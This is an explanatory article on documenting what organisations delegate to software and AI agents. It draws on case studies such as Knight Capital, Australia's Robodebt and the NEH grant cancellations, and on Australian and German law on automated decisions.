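# Keeping records of what was delegated to AI and why

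## What a delegation record is

A delegation record documents a decision or task that a person or organisation has given to someone else, or to a machine, to carry out with the giver's authority. Public bodies have long kept such records for people. A minister who lets an official sign permits, for example, will normally put that in writing. Software complicates the practice because staff may not think of adopting it as handing over authority. A department may buy a program that ranks applications, build another that drafts letters and switch on a third that came with its office software. Years later an auditor, a court or a new manager may want to know which decisions the machines make, who agreed to that, and why. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, add to the difficulty because one instruction can set off hundreds of actions, some through other agents.

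### Delegating and using a tool

An office delegates a decision to a program when the program's output determines what happens next, or does so in practice because the people who could overrule it hardly ever do. For example, an office has delegated the decision on a claim if it pays or withholds money according to a program's output and nobody weighs the result. A caseworker who looks up the claimant's payment history and then decides on the claim has only used a tool. The office, as the delegator, remains answerable for the decisions it delegates. Lawyers often use "delegation" more narrowly, to mean the formal transfer of a legal power.

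The "in practice" half of the test has a parallel in European data protection law. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan, and the banks do the lending. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that scoring counts as an automated decision insofar as the banks give the score "a determining role" in granting credit, according to its press release (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). According to a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German referring court's description of lending practice, in which banks draw "strongly" on the score.

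A delegation record has to describe a particular use of a system, not just the product. In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, each of which could apply for different help. Clerks had the final say, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show them overriding the system in just under 1 case in 100. The low figure could mean that clerks agreed with the scores, but the article gives other causes. Most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many offices the computer in effect made the decision, while in others clerks treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. Using the same software can therefore amount to delegation in one office but not in another, and a rise in caseload could lead the second office to start delegating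 too, without any change to the code.

The line is often easier to see with agents. *Delegation Rights* (2026) contrasts them with search engines, which return links, and browser extensions, which usually leave the user to decide on and carry out each transaction. An agent with access to a user's account can read information, fill in forms and coordinate a sequence of steps. Its authority is derivative, meaning that it acts for the account holder and within their permission. It also has more room for judgement than older automation because, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out, agents interpret vague and incomplete instructions in ordinary language. At the other extreme, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) leaves out tasks so simple that a subroutine, a small routine inside a larger program, could handle them, and few organisations would want a record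 for every spreadsheet formula.

Definitions of delegation differ on what the delegator gives up. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define it as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. In *PROV DM*, the World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 standard for describing where things came from, the delegator "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work". The standard's example is a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a head of department, who acts for a university. All of them bear some responsibility, but the standard does not specify how much each has. The second definition is more useful for record-keeping because software cannot appear before a court or pay compensation. If accountability moved with the task, a wronged person would have nobody to claim against.

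### What a complete record contains

A later reader of a delegation record needs to know seven things: what the organisation delegated, who delegated it, to which system and version, within what limits, why, until when, and how to withdraw the delegation.

The first needs a precise answer because "fraud detection" could mean choosing which claims staff examine or refusing claims outright. The version matters because retraining a model or changing its cut-off score can change how people are treated without changing the model's name.

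The limits of a delegation include its scope, meaning the actions and resources it covers, and how closely people stay involved. Users seem to separate the two readily. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged how much work an AI should do separately from where authority over consequential decisions should remain. An office could let an agent do nearly all the work on a case but keep the decision entirely with its staff.

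The reason explains why the office gave this work to this program when it could have used a person or something simpler. It is easy to confuse with the program's purpose, such as finding fraud. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) keeps the two apart by proposing two documents for software teams, one to justify using an agent instead of a simpler alternative and the other to set the terms on which the agent works.

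An end date forces somebody to review the delegation. Withdrawing, or revoking, a delegation ends the authority to act under it, but how much that achieves depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the task characteristics that should shape delegation: a person can discard a drafted email, but a sent email, a financial trade or a deleted database has effects outside the system, so these tasks call for stricter control.

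No standard format covers all seven. The delegation link in W3C's model has fields for the delegate, the responsible party and, optionally, the activity. It has no dedicated fields for limits, reason or end date, though users can add their own attributes. The standard's example labels one link "contract" and another "line-management".

### A benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office pays advances to new claimants who cannot wait for their first regular payment. In 2025 it delegates fraud triage (choosing which requests staff should examine before payment) to a scoring tool, and a year later it delegates case preparation to an AI agent. Its delegation record might look like this.

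| Question | Fraud triage | Case preparation |
|---|---|---|
| What did the office delegate? | Choosing which advance requests an investigator examines; the office pays the rest without a fraud check | Collecting documents, asking claimants for missing evidence, drafting a case file with a recommendation |
| Who delegated it? | Director of benefit operations, 1 April 2025 | Head of claims, with the director's consent, 1 September 2026 |
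| To which system and version? | Risk-scoring model 3.2, cut-off score 0.80 | Case agent 1.4, with the instructions approved on 20 August 2026 |
| Within what limits? | Advance requests only; may hold a request for two working days; may not refuse one | May read files of open claims and send one evidence letter per claim; may not approve, refuse or pay; may not use sub-agents |
| For what reason? | Staff can examine 2 requests in 100; in a trial the tool found three times as much fraud as random selection | Caseworkers spend a third of their time collecting documents; a simpler form-filling program failed on incomplete files |
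| Until when? | 31 March 2027, or any change of model or cut-off | 28 February 2027, or any change of model or instructions |
| How can someone withdraw it? | Director switches back to random selection; investigators clear the requests on hold | Head of claims cancels the agent's access; caseworkers take over open files and correct any mistaken letters |

The office is imaginary, but its scoring tool resembles one at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which uses machine learning to identify risky requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. The public entry for that tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives a numerical reason for using it: in 2024–25 the model was around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control sample. A later reader can check whether that still holds. DWP paid 1.4 million advances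 that year, worth £0.8 billion, and estimated fraud and error on them at between zero and £60 million.

Such an office has delegated less than it first appears, because people still decide which requests to refuse. DWP told Parliament that over three years its staff had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high-risk, directly saving less than £5 million. However, nobody in the imaginary office examines requests that score below the cut-off, so the office has fully delegated the decision not to check the great majority of claimants for fraud.

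On paper, the agent prepares recommendations and a caseworker decides. But if caseworkers started signing those recommendations unread, for the same reasons that kept Polish clerks from overriding their system, the office would have delegated the decision too. The first row of the right-hand column would then no longer be true.

### Partial records

Organisations already keep several kinds of record that hold some of this information. The oldest is the delegation register, an official list of the legal powers that an office-holder or body has passed to others. The benefits office's register would show that the director may verify claims, but it would usually omit the scoring tool and the reason for using it, because its entries concern people and posts.

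An algorithm register is a structured list, usually public, of the automated systems an organisation uses; US agencies call theirs AI inventories. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, found that the most common items are the system's name, a description of what it does and the unit responsible for it. The ten most common items also include technical methods, data sources and source code, but not the reason for the delegation, its end date or how to withdraw it. Dutch registers, however, tend to publish a justification for adopting the system.

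Reasons may also appear in an impact assessment, a questionnaire or report on a system's likely effects that an organisation completes before or during use. Canada's federal departments must complete and publish one before they deploy an automated decision system, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). But an assessment completed before launch describes the system as planned, so it may omit the version now running, the end date and the process for withdrawal.

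The remaining records come from software engineering. Provenance is the documented origin and history of a thing. For software, it often takes the form of attestations, which are signed, machine-readable statements about how someone made or approved a piece of code. With good provenance, the benefits office could prove which build of the scoring tool it runs, but not who allowed that build to pick out claimants, why, or for how long.

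A token, the digital credential a program presents to show what it may do, records those limits better. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a user named Alice, who issues a credential that lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The credential records who gave the permission, who received it, its limit and when it expires, but not Alice's reason for giving it. A credential that identifies an agent also does not necessarily identify the version of the model behind it.

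Finally, an event log is a time-ordered record of individual actions. It could show the office that the agent opened a file at 10:02 and sent a letter at 10:05, but not whether anyone had authorised the agent to write to that claimant, or why. Even an office that kept all six kinds of record would have to match the director's legal power to the register entry and the agent's token by hand, unless the records shared an identifier.

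### Public registers since 2020

Of these records, the algorithm register is the one researchers have counted worldwide. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026), a study of register fields across 72 countries, places the two cities among the earliest adopters. In December 2020, a US executive order required every federal agency to list its uses of AI, apart from classified and sensitive ones.

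By May 2024 Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, writing for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, had found 69 active registers of government systems. Their November update listed 83 registers, of which 75 were active and the rest were under construction or had closed. The United States had 37 of the active ones, partly because of the executive order, and the Netherlands had 14. National bodies had published 49 of the 83, and universities, civil society groups and private organisations ran 13.

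The number of registers is a poor guide to how many systems they list. The largest national register that Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena examined, the US federal inventory, listed 710 systems, while some registers listed six or none. Amsterdam's pioneering register listed four systems when the Dutch national register had 41 under the city's name. Registers can also go offline, as Colombia's dashboard did in May 2023 because the government had not renewed a software licence.

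Almost all OECD governments use AI, but few require their agencies to list how they use it. The OECD found that 35 of 36 member countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only Australia, Canada and Estonia required agencies to report their uses to a central repository, which could be internal. Another ten countries had a repository to which agencies could contribute voluntarily, and the other 23 had no central list. Six countries had a register open to the public. The figures cover 2023 and 2024 and exclude Germany and the United States, which did not take part in the survey, so the country with the most registers is missing. Some governments have acted since then. Japan, for example, now requires each ministry to list its AI systems and report the list regularly to the national Digital Agency.

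## How organisations lose track of what they delegated

An organisation can lose track of a delegation in at least five ways. Staff can gradually come to treat a program's advice as the decision. The organisation can buy software without noticing that it includes a function that makes decisions. An old function can stay ready to run after everyone has forgotten it. The reason for a delegation can be left out of a briefing, or lost when the only person who knew it leaves. And staff can ask a general-purpose chatbot to make a judgment without telling anyone. Most of the detailed evidence comes from cases that ended in a heavy loss, a public inquiry or a lawsuit, because those gave somebody the legal power to go through the files.

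### Advice that becomes the decision

When an office brings in a program to advise its staff, its documents will usually describe the program as advisory. Practice can then change while the documents stay the same. The advice proves right most of the time, caseloads rise, staff check less, and eventually hardly anyone overrules the program. Poland's job-centre clerks also had the final say on paper but rarely used it. When delegation happens gradually, it has no clear starting date, and nobody has to sign off on it or give a reason for it.

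Even people inside an organisation may be unable to tell whether a program's output is a recommendation or a decision. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote an AI tool to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit that President Trump had created that year to cut federal spending. According to ProPublica (2025), which obtained the code from a source, the tool read roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning dispensable. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia had told the model to cancel anything not "directly supporting patient care", and ProPublica reported in a companion article that the tool flagged the department's internet service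 as a result.

Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it, and the department described multiple reviews by contracting experts and senior staff. But many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before the tool arrived, staff had sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited them to 255 characters. If reviewers still worked under such conditions afterwards, the tool's list largely determined which contracts were cancelled. The public evidence does not settle whether it did. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica could match at least two dozen cancellations to the list. Lavingia left DOGE after less than two months, so the person best able to explain the tool's criteria was no longer there to ask. ProPublica learned his reasoning by interviewing him.

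### Functions inside bought software

When an organisation buys software, its files normally show the product, the price and the number of licences, but they may not show that the software makes decisions. Suppose the benefits office buys a case-management system with a "priority" field that sorts the queue of claims. Caseworkers start at the top and on busy days don't reach the bottom, so the supplier's sorting rule determines who waits longest for money. The office has delegated that decision, although its purchasing staff thought they were replacing a filing system.

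A rule in purchased software may be a default setting that a developer chose for a different customer, and the reason for it may exist only at the supplier. An update can also add a decision-making function years after anyone at the office last read the contract. The German banks that used SCHUFA's credit scores at least knew they were buying a score. An office that does not realise a function is making decisions has no reason to list it, which is one way systems are left out of public registers.

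### Knight Capital's forgotten function

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

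Knight had delegated placing orders to an automated router, SMARS. The router received a large "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent order was filled. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. It didn't test Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that the function would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

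In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no setting that had once turned on the old function. With the old code deleted, a "yes" would start the new function. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

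When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

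From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who recognised the name as that of a retired trading function would have had almost an hour and a half to investigate. Once the losses began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still held Power Peg too, so the flag began to start it there.

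Knight did keep records of its controls, since an SEC rule required brokers to describe them in writing. The compliance department's first description was incomplete. Later versions left out entire trading groups, one of which Knight added only in July 2012, nearly a year after the rule took effect. In its first review, Knight mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting the description before they could evaluate anything, and they never considered unused code. An inventory of the systems in use would also have omitted Power Peg, because Knight believed it no longer used it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

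### Robodebt's missing legal advice

At Knight, people forgot that a function could still run. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, everyone knew the system was running, but the legal objection to it did not reach the people who needed to know about it. Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that demanded repayment from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits, in some cases as far back as 2010–11. The Department of Human Services (DHS) developed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward in the 2015 budget, according to a summary of the July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry.

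The scheme relied on "income averaging", which spread annual earnings from tax records evenly over the year, even though a person's benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and correctly report no earnings while on benefit. Averaging makes it look as if this person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefit, and so owes money. APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator, summarised the inquiry's findings that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income-calculation rules in the Social Security Act.

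A second department, Social Services, learned of the plan in October 2014 and sought its own legal advice, according to the legal journal LSJ. In November, before the scheme began, its lawyers answered that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to DHS at the time, and DHS had made clear that it would develop the proposal alone.

On 16 January 2015, DHS sent its minister, Marise Payne, a brief on the draft proposal, then titled "PAYG clean-up" after Australia's pay-as-you-go income tax. The brief identified a potential need to change the law on averaging, and Social Services also raised its concerns with DHS directly. But the warning had disappeared by the time the scheme became a budget measure. Two recommendations on the website of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme address this gap. Under these, every new policy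 proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, separately from any law needed to authorise the spending, and officials should attach any legal advice on that question.

By January 2017 DHS's lawyers were looking for arguments to support a method the department was already using. Mark Gladman, a DHS deputy general counsel, recalled telling a colleague that the arguments they had found were "weak", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). He urged the department to get urgent advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, although lawyers at Social Services had answered the legal question more than two years earlier.

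*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the inquiry's description of Robodebt as "a costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms". Many recipients had felt like criminals over debts they might not owe. Trying to establish who had known what also took a lot of work. The inquiry lasted about ten months and filled 990 pages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) then investigated whether six people had engaged in corrupt conduct, and its account of the "PAYG Clean Up" proposal alone runs to about a hundred pages. Years later, it can be very hard to tell from the files whether advice was lost by accident or somebody withheld it.

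### A chatbot at the humanities endowment

Knight and DHS built their systems as official projects, but a single employee can delegate a judgment to a general-purpose chatbot in an afternoon, without a project, purchase or approval. In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that funds research, museums and archives. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the selection. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how they did it.

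NEH staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as unrelated. He pasted 1,162 short grant descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He also told it to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the organisations that sued. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

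ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes and for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but no for a project on war literature for veterans and others in West Texas. Fox added the answers to the spreadsheets of grants to cancel under the heading "DEI Rationale". Nobody had told him to use a language model, according to Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive*.

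Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the lists without learning where the explanations came from. He later testified that he did not consider AI a suitable tool for the job. When he asked DOGE to spare grants whose "rationale" showed no link to DEI, Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and he conceded in an email that "it's your decision". Fox then sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name. Formally, DOGE only advised agencies, but McMahon found that it had made the decisions.

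How much ChatGPT itself decided is less clear. About 1,477 grants were on the lists to cancel and only about 40 survived, so roughly 97% were lost. The two men also searched for keywords and treated grants from the Biden years as suspect. If they rejected McDonald's request to respect a "no" from ChatGPT, that answer gave a grant little protection. In many cases the chatbot may only have supplied a reason for a cancellation they wanted anyway. The government argued in its defence that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. PBS reported that McMahon rejected this argument because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

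The facts came out only because grant recipients and their associations sued in May 2025. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision. None of them explained how the grants had been selected or mentioned AI. In December the court ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence themselves. About 3,700 more documents followed, including the ChatGPT spreadsheet, and Fox and Cavanaugh testified in January 2026. On 7 May McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

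### What a delegation record would have changed

Knight's files did not make clear what the firm still delegated, until when, or how to withdraw it. A record ending Power Peg's delegation in 2003 might have prevented the loss, but only if withdrawal had meant deleting the code and someone had checked the deletion. A note that the function was "no longer in use" would have been accurate but would not have helped. The SEC pointed to simpler safeguards: having a second person check the installation, or testing the old code in 2005. On the day of the loss, a record linking the name Power Peg to the reused flag could have helped staff understand the emails and kept them from removing the new code from the servers that were working correctly.

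With Robodebt, the missing answers were the legal limits of the delegation and the justification for exceeding them. A record that included the November 2014 advice could have stopped the scheme before it sent any demands, which makes this the strongest of the cases for prevention. But ministers would still have had to read the advice and act on it. DHS went ahead despite its own January brief and Social Services' concerns, so the main effect of a record might have been that nobody could later claim not to have known.

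The NEH's official record did not show who had chosen which grants to cancel, what test they had applied, or which AI system had helped. Recording this would probably not have saved the grants, since DOGE overruled McDonald when he objected to some of the cancellations, but it would have spared the plaintiffs months of litigation over basic facts. A rule that staff must report their use of chatbots depends on the people least likely to follow it. Fox's working spreadsheet, which held the grant descriptions beside ChatGPT's answers, eventually exposed the method. He had made it to process the grants quickly, and if he had not saved the answers, the court might never have learned how ChatGPT had classified the grants.

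## How the law hands a decision to a computer

When one official decides in another's place, public law usually requires a document showing who allowed it. The rules for computer programs are often looser, and some statutes let an office-holder use a program to make decisions without requiring anyone to write the arrangement down. In Australia, for example, social security law has let programs make decisions since 2001, but the rules parliament passed for disability support in August 2026 are much more detailed.

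### How one official delegates to another

A legal delegation starts with a statute that gives a power to an office-holder, such as a minister, and allows that person to delegate it. The office-holder then signs a written instrument naming the power, the recipient (usually a post, so that the delegation still applies when staff change) and any conditions. *Business Grants Hub*, a summary by the law firm Sprintlaw, describes a 2026 Australian instrument that lets certain industry department officials use Treasury powers to run a grants programme. The instrument limits the size of a single grant agreement, requires officials to consult the Treasury before acting and gives directions about record-keeping.

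Officials normally state their authority when they use a delegated power. In June 2025 a senior official, Amy Fox, signed the Department of Finance's *Public Governance, Performance and Accountability (Section 75 Transfers) Determination 2025-2026* (2025) "as subdelegate of the Minister for Finance". A subdelegate receives a power from a delegate, so anyone who doubts Fox's authority can ask for two documents, the minister's delegation and the one that passed the power on to her.

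A delegation register collects such instruments in one list. Under Queensland's Local Government Act 2009, a council can delegate powers to its chief executive, who can pass them on to an "appropriately qualified" employee or contractor. The chief executive must enter all these delegations in a register that the public can inspect. A regulation under the Act requires each entry to give the recipient's name or title and describe the power, including the legal provision behind it. If the council made the delegation, the entry must also summarise the council's resolution, including its date, any conditions and any resolution number. The council must review its delegations to the chief executive every year.

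The Queensland fields cover what the council delegated, to whom and within what limits, but not why or until when. They also don't show what that person then did with the power. Western Australia's local-government rules do require officials who use a delegated power to record how and when they used it, and which people outside the council it directly affected.

### Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act

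Australia's social security law gives most decisions to the Secretary, the head of the responsible department. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to be used, under the Secretary's control, for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under that law. A decision that a program makes under such an arrangement legally counts as the Secretary's own.

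This second rule keeps a person answerable. If the program refuses a claim, the claimant can challenge the refusal as a decision of the Secretary. The program also has no powers that the Secretary lacks, so section 6A could not make Robodebt's income averaging lawful.

Section 6A does not require the Secretary to put the arrangement in writing, list the programs, publish anything or tell claimants that a program made the decision. Someone tracing a decision may find the statute and a letter to the claimant, but no instrument linking the two.

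The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation with provisions for automated decision-making. Some provisions only authorise the use of a program, while newer ones tend to add safeguards. For example, under a 2024 law on text-message sender names, the head of the communications regulator must publish that an arrangement to use a program exists and which provisions it covers.

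Advice to departments on drafting new laws is now stricter than section 6A. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) says that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under legislation, and that the law must name a post whose holder has ultimate responsibility. In earlier guidance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) calls it good practice to require whoever controls the system to notify the people it makes decisions about.

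Australia's freedom of information law requires most agencies to publish information that helps them make decisions affecting the public. In January 2026 the federal information commissioner's office reported on the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they were automating decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and none of the 23 had published a policy on their use. Some of the agencies that disclosed nothing may not have been using their authority, but an outsider could not tell whether they were.

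### Whether a decision needs a mind

Laws like section 6A specify who legally made a decision that a program produced. Without such a law, a court may have to determine whether anyone made a decision at all. The Full Court of Australia's Federal Court considered that question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 a tax officer entered details of the case into a system that produced letters from a template. The letter said that the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including estimated interest. Pintarich paid it. The office later said that he still owed interest, because the officer had never decided to waive it and had not checked the letter before it went out.

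Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision normally requires both reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing it outwardly. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so it did not bind the office. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, since agencies already make decisions without human thought. He also argued that an office should not be able to disown what looks like its decision by pointing to what an official privately had in mind. The High Court refused permission to appeal.

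The majority's test stops a faulty template from giving away public money, and it fits the idea that a discretion requires somebody to think about the case. But the recipient of a letter cannot know what an official was thinking. The test also makes it harder to challenge an automated outcome, because a court might find that there is no decision to review. The majority thought the facts unusual, and provisions like section 6A avoid the problem where they apply, but it remains unresolved elsewhere. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, lists the meaning of "decision" among the issues raised in legal writing on Robodebt.

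The case shows the value of recording a human decision separately from the letter that announces it. A short file note, such as "payment plan agreed, interest not waived", would have given both sides a better record of the decision than the officer's later account.

### Germany's limit on full automation

German law puts more weight on the kind of decision. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated administrative act, such as a permit or refusal, only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, while a margin of assessment is the leeway courts leave to the authority in applying an open-ended term.

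A fee set by a vehicle's weight could meet the second condition, but a choice between closing a business and warning it could not. The rule therefore keeps programs from deciding the cases where a later reader would most need to know how somebody weighed the facts.

Section 35a does not govern taxes and social benefits, which have their own provisions allowing full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also covers only full automation, so an authority can avoid it by having a clerk confirm each result, even if the clerk hardly ever disagrees, as in Poland's job centres. The section itself does not require a register of automated acts.

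### Australia's disability scheme

Australia has now done the opposite. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) spends more than A$50 billion a year on support for people with permanent and significant disability. On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a bill to reform the scheme, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website, NDIS (2026). The automation rules took effect a week later.

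They let the chief executive of the agency running the scheme arrange for programs to take action under listed sections of the law. The minister can add sections through an instrument that Parliament may strike down. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's fact sheet, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), gives processing claims and payments as examples, but the legal power is much wider. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says it includes "evaluative determinations", which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. So, eight years after *Pintarich*, the law lets a program carry out a step that the law itself describes in mental terms.

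In return, the chief executive has to keep and publish far more than section 6A demands:

- The arrangement to use a program must be in writing.
- For each evaluative determination, a published "standard operating procedure instrument" must set out how to make it. The chief executive must first be satisfied that the relevant circumstances are objective enough for a program to detect.
- A statement about the arrangement must appear on the agency's website. For certain arrangements, an amendment of 1 July requires details at least seven days before the start.
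- If the law requires notice of an action, the notice must say that a program took it.
- The annual report must include information on when the chief executive was not satisfied with a program's action or replaced it.

The memorandum's overview of these duties does not include recording the program's version, an end date or the reason for choosing a program over staff.

The operating procedure is the most useful of these records because outsiders can read the rule in it. It also shows the main objection to automating a discretion. The instrument sets out how a determination should always be made, but a discretion exists so that officials can treat an unusual case differently. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's 2026 note warns that Senate committees look for the risk of a system "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria" where each case needs its own judgement. The chief executive's power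 to replace a wrong result helps only if somebody notices that the case was unusual.

Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, told a Senate committee in May that they knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly authorised automating discretionary decisions. They wanted the bill to keep such decisions with people unless automation clearly benefited the person affected. They also asked the government to explain, before proposing any such provision, why handing the decision to a computer was appropriate. Later readers could then learn why the law allowed automation, though not why each program was adopted under it.

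### Proposals for the whole government

The disability rules apply to only one scheme. After the Robodebt inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework, the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in November 2024. The department's options included plain-language notices, published business rules, regular audits backed by good record-keeping, and statistics that agencies could report to a central registry. Brennan and colleagues noted in May 2026 that the department had published no results. In July the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework, iTnews reported, but the announcement did not settle what agencies would have to record.

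On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would require agencies to be open about where they automate decisions and to let people oversee and override high-risk ones (Kate Chaney, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would also create a public register of automated government systems under the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies (Kate Chaney, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, 2026). Bills from individual members seldom pass without government support. That month The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to government-wide safeguards.

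From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, including some that are only partly automated, according to the law firm Hamilton Locke's guide *Transparency in automated decision-making*. The policies must cover the kinds of decision and the kinds of personal information used, but they need not identify who authorised a particular program.

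### Listing programs in a delegation register

An organisation could try adding its programs as delegates to its existing delegation register. Every entry starts from a legal power, so a reader could look up the power to suspend a payment and see everyone and everything that exercises it. The yearly review would also cover programs. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* records that the Law Council of Australia told a Senate inquiry there should be "greater clarity" about which government decisions AI or automation affects, and such a list would provide some.

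Since November 2025, Australian aged care assessors have had to enter an older person's details into a tool that sets the person's level of funding. Assessors could not override the result even when they thought it was wrong, and a Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. A register that named only officials would have left out the tool and listed people who could not change the outcome.

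The legal objection is that a program cannot be a delegate in the ordinary sense. Queensland's phrase "appropriately qualified employee or contractor" plainly refers to a person. Under Australia's federal interpretation statute, a delegate relies on their own opinion or state of mind when a power depends on the office-holder's. Section 6A instead attributes the program's decision to the Secretary. Naming a program as delegate in the record would not create authority that the statute withheld, and it could suggest that responsibility had moved to the software.

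A program's entry could also be out of date after the next update, whereas a delegation to "the planning manager" can stay accurate through several managers. A law can make seniority a condition of delegation. The August disability amendments, for instance, let commission staff of a set grade ban unsafe providers, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026).

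Even a well-kept delegation register would be incomplete, because it covers legal powers and much automation happens before anyone formally uses a power. In one example from the Attorney-General's Department, an official signs a computer's recommendation without significant analysis. The register would list only the official in that case.

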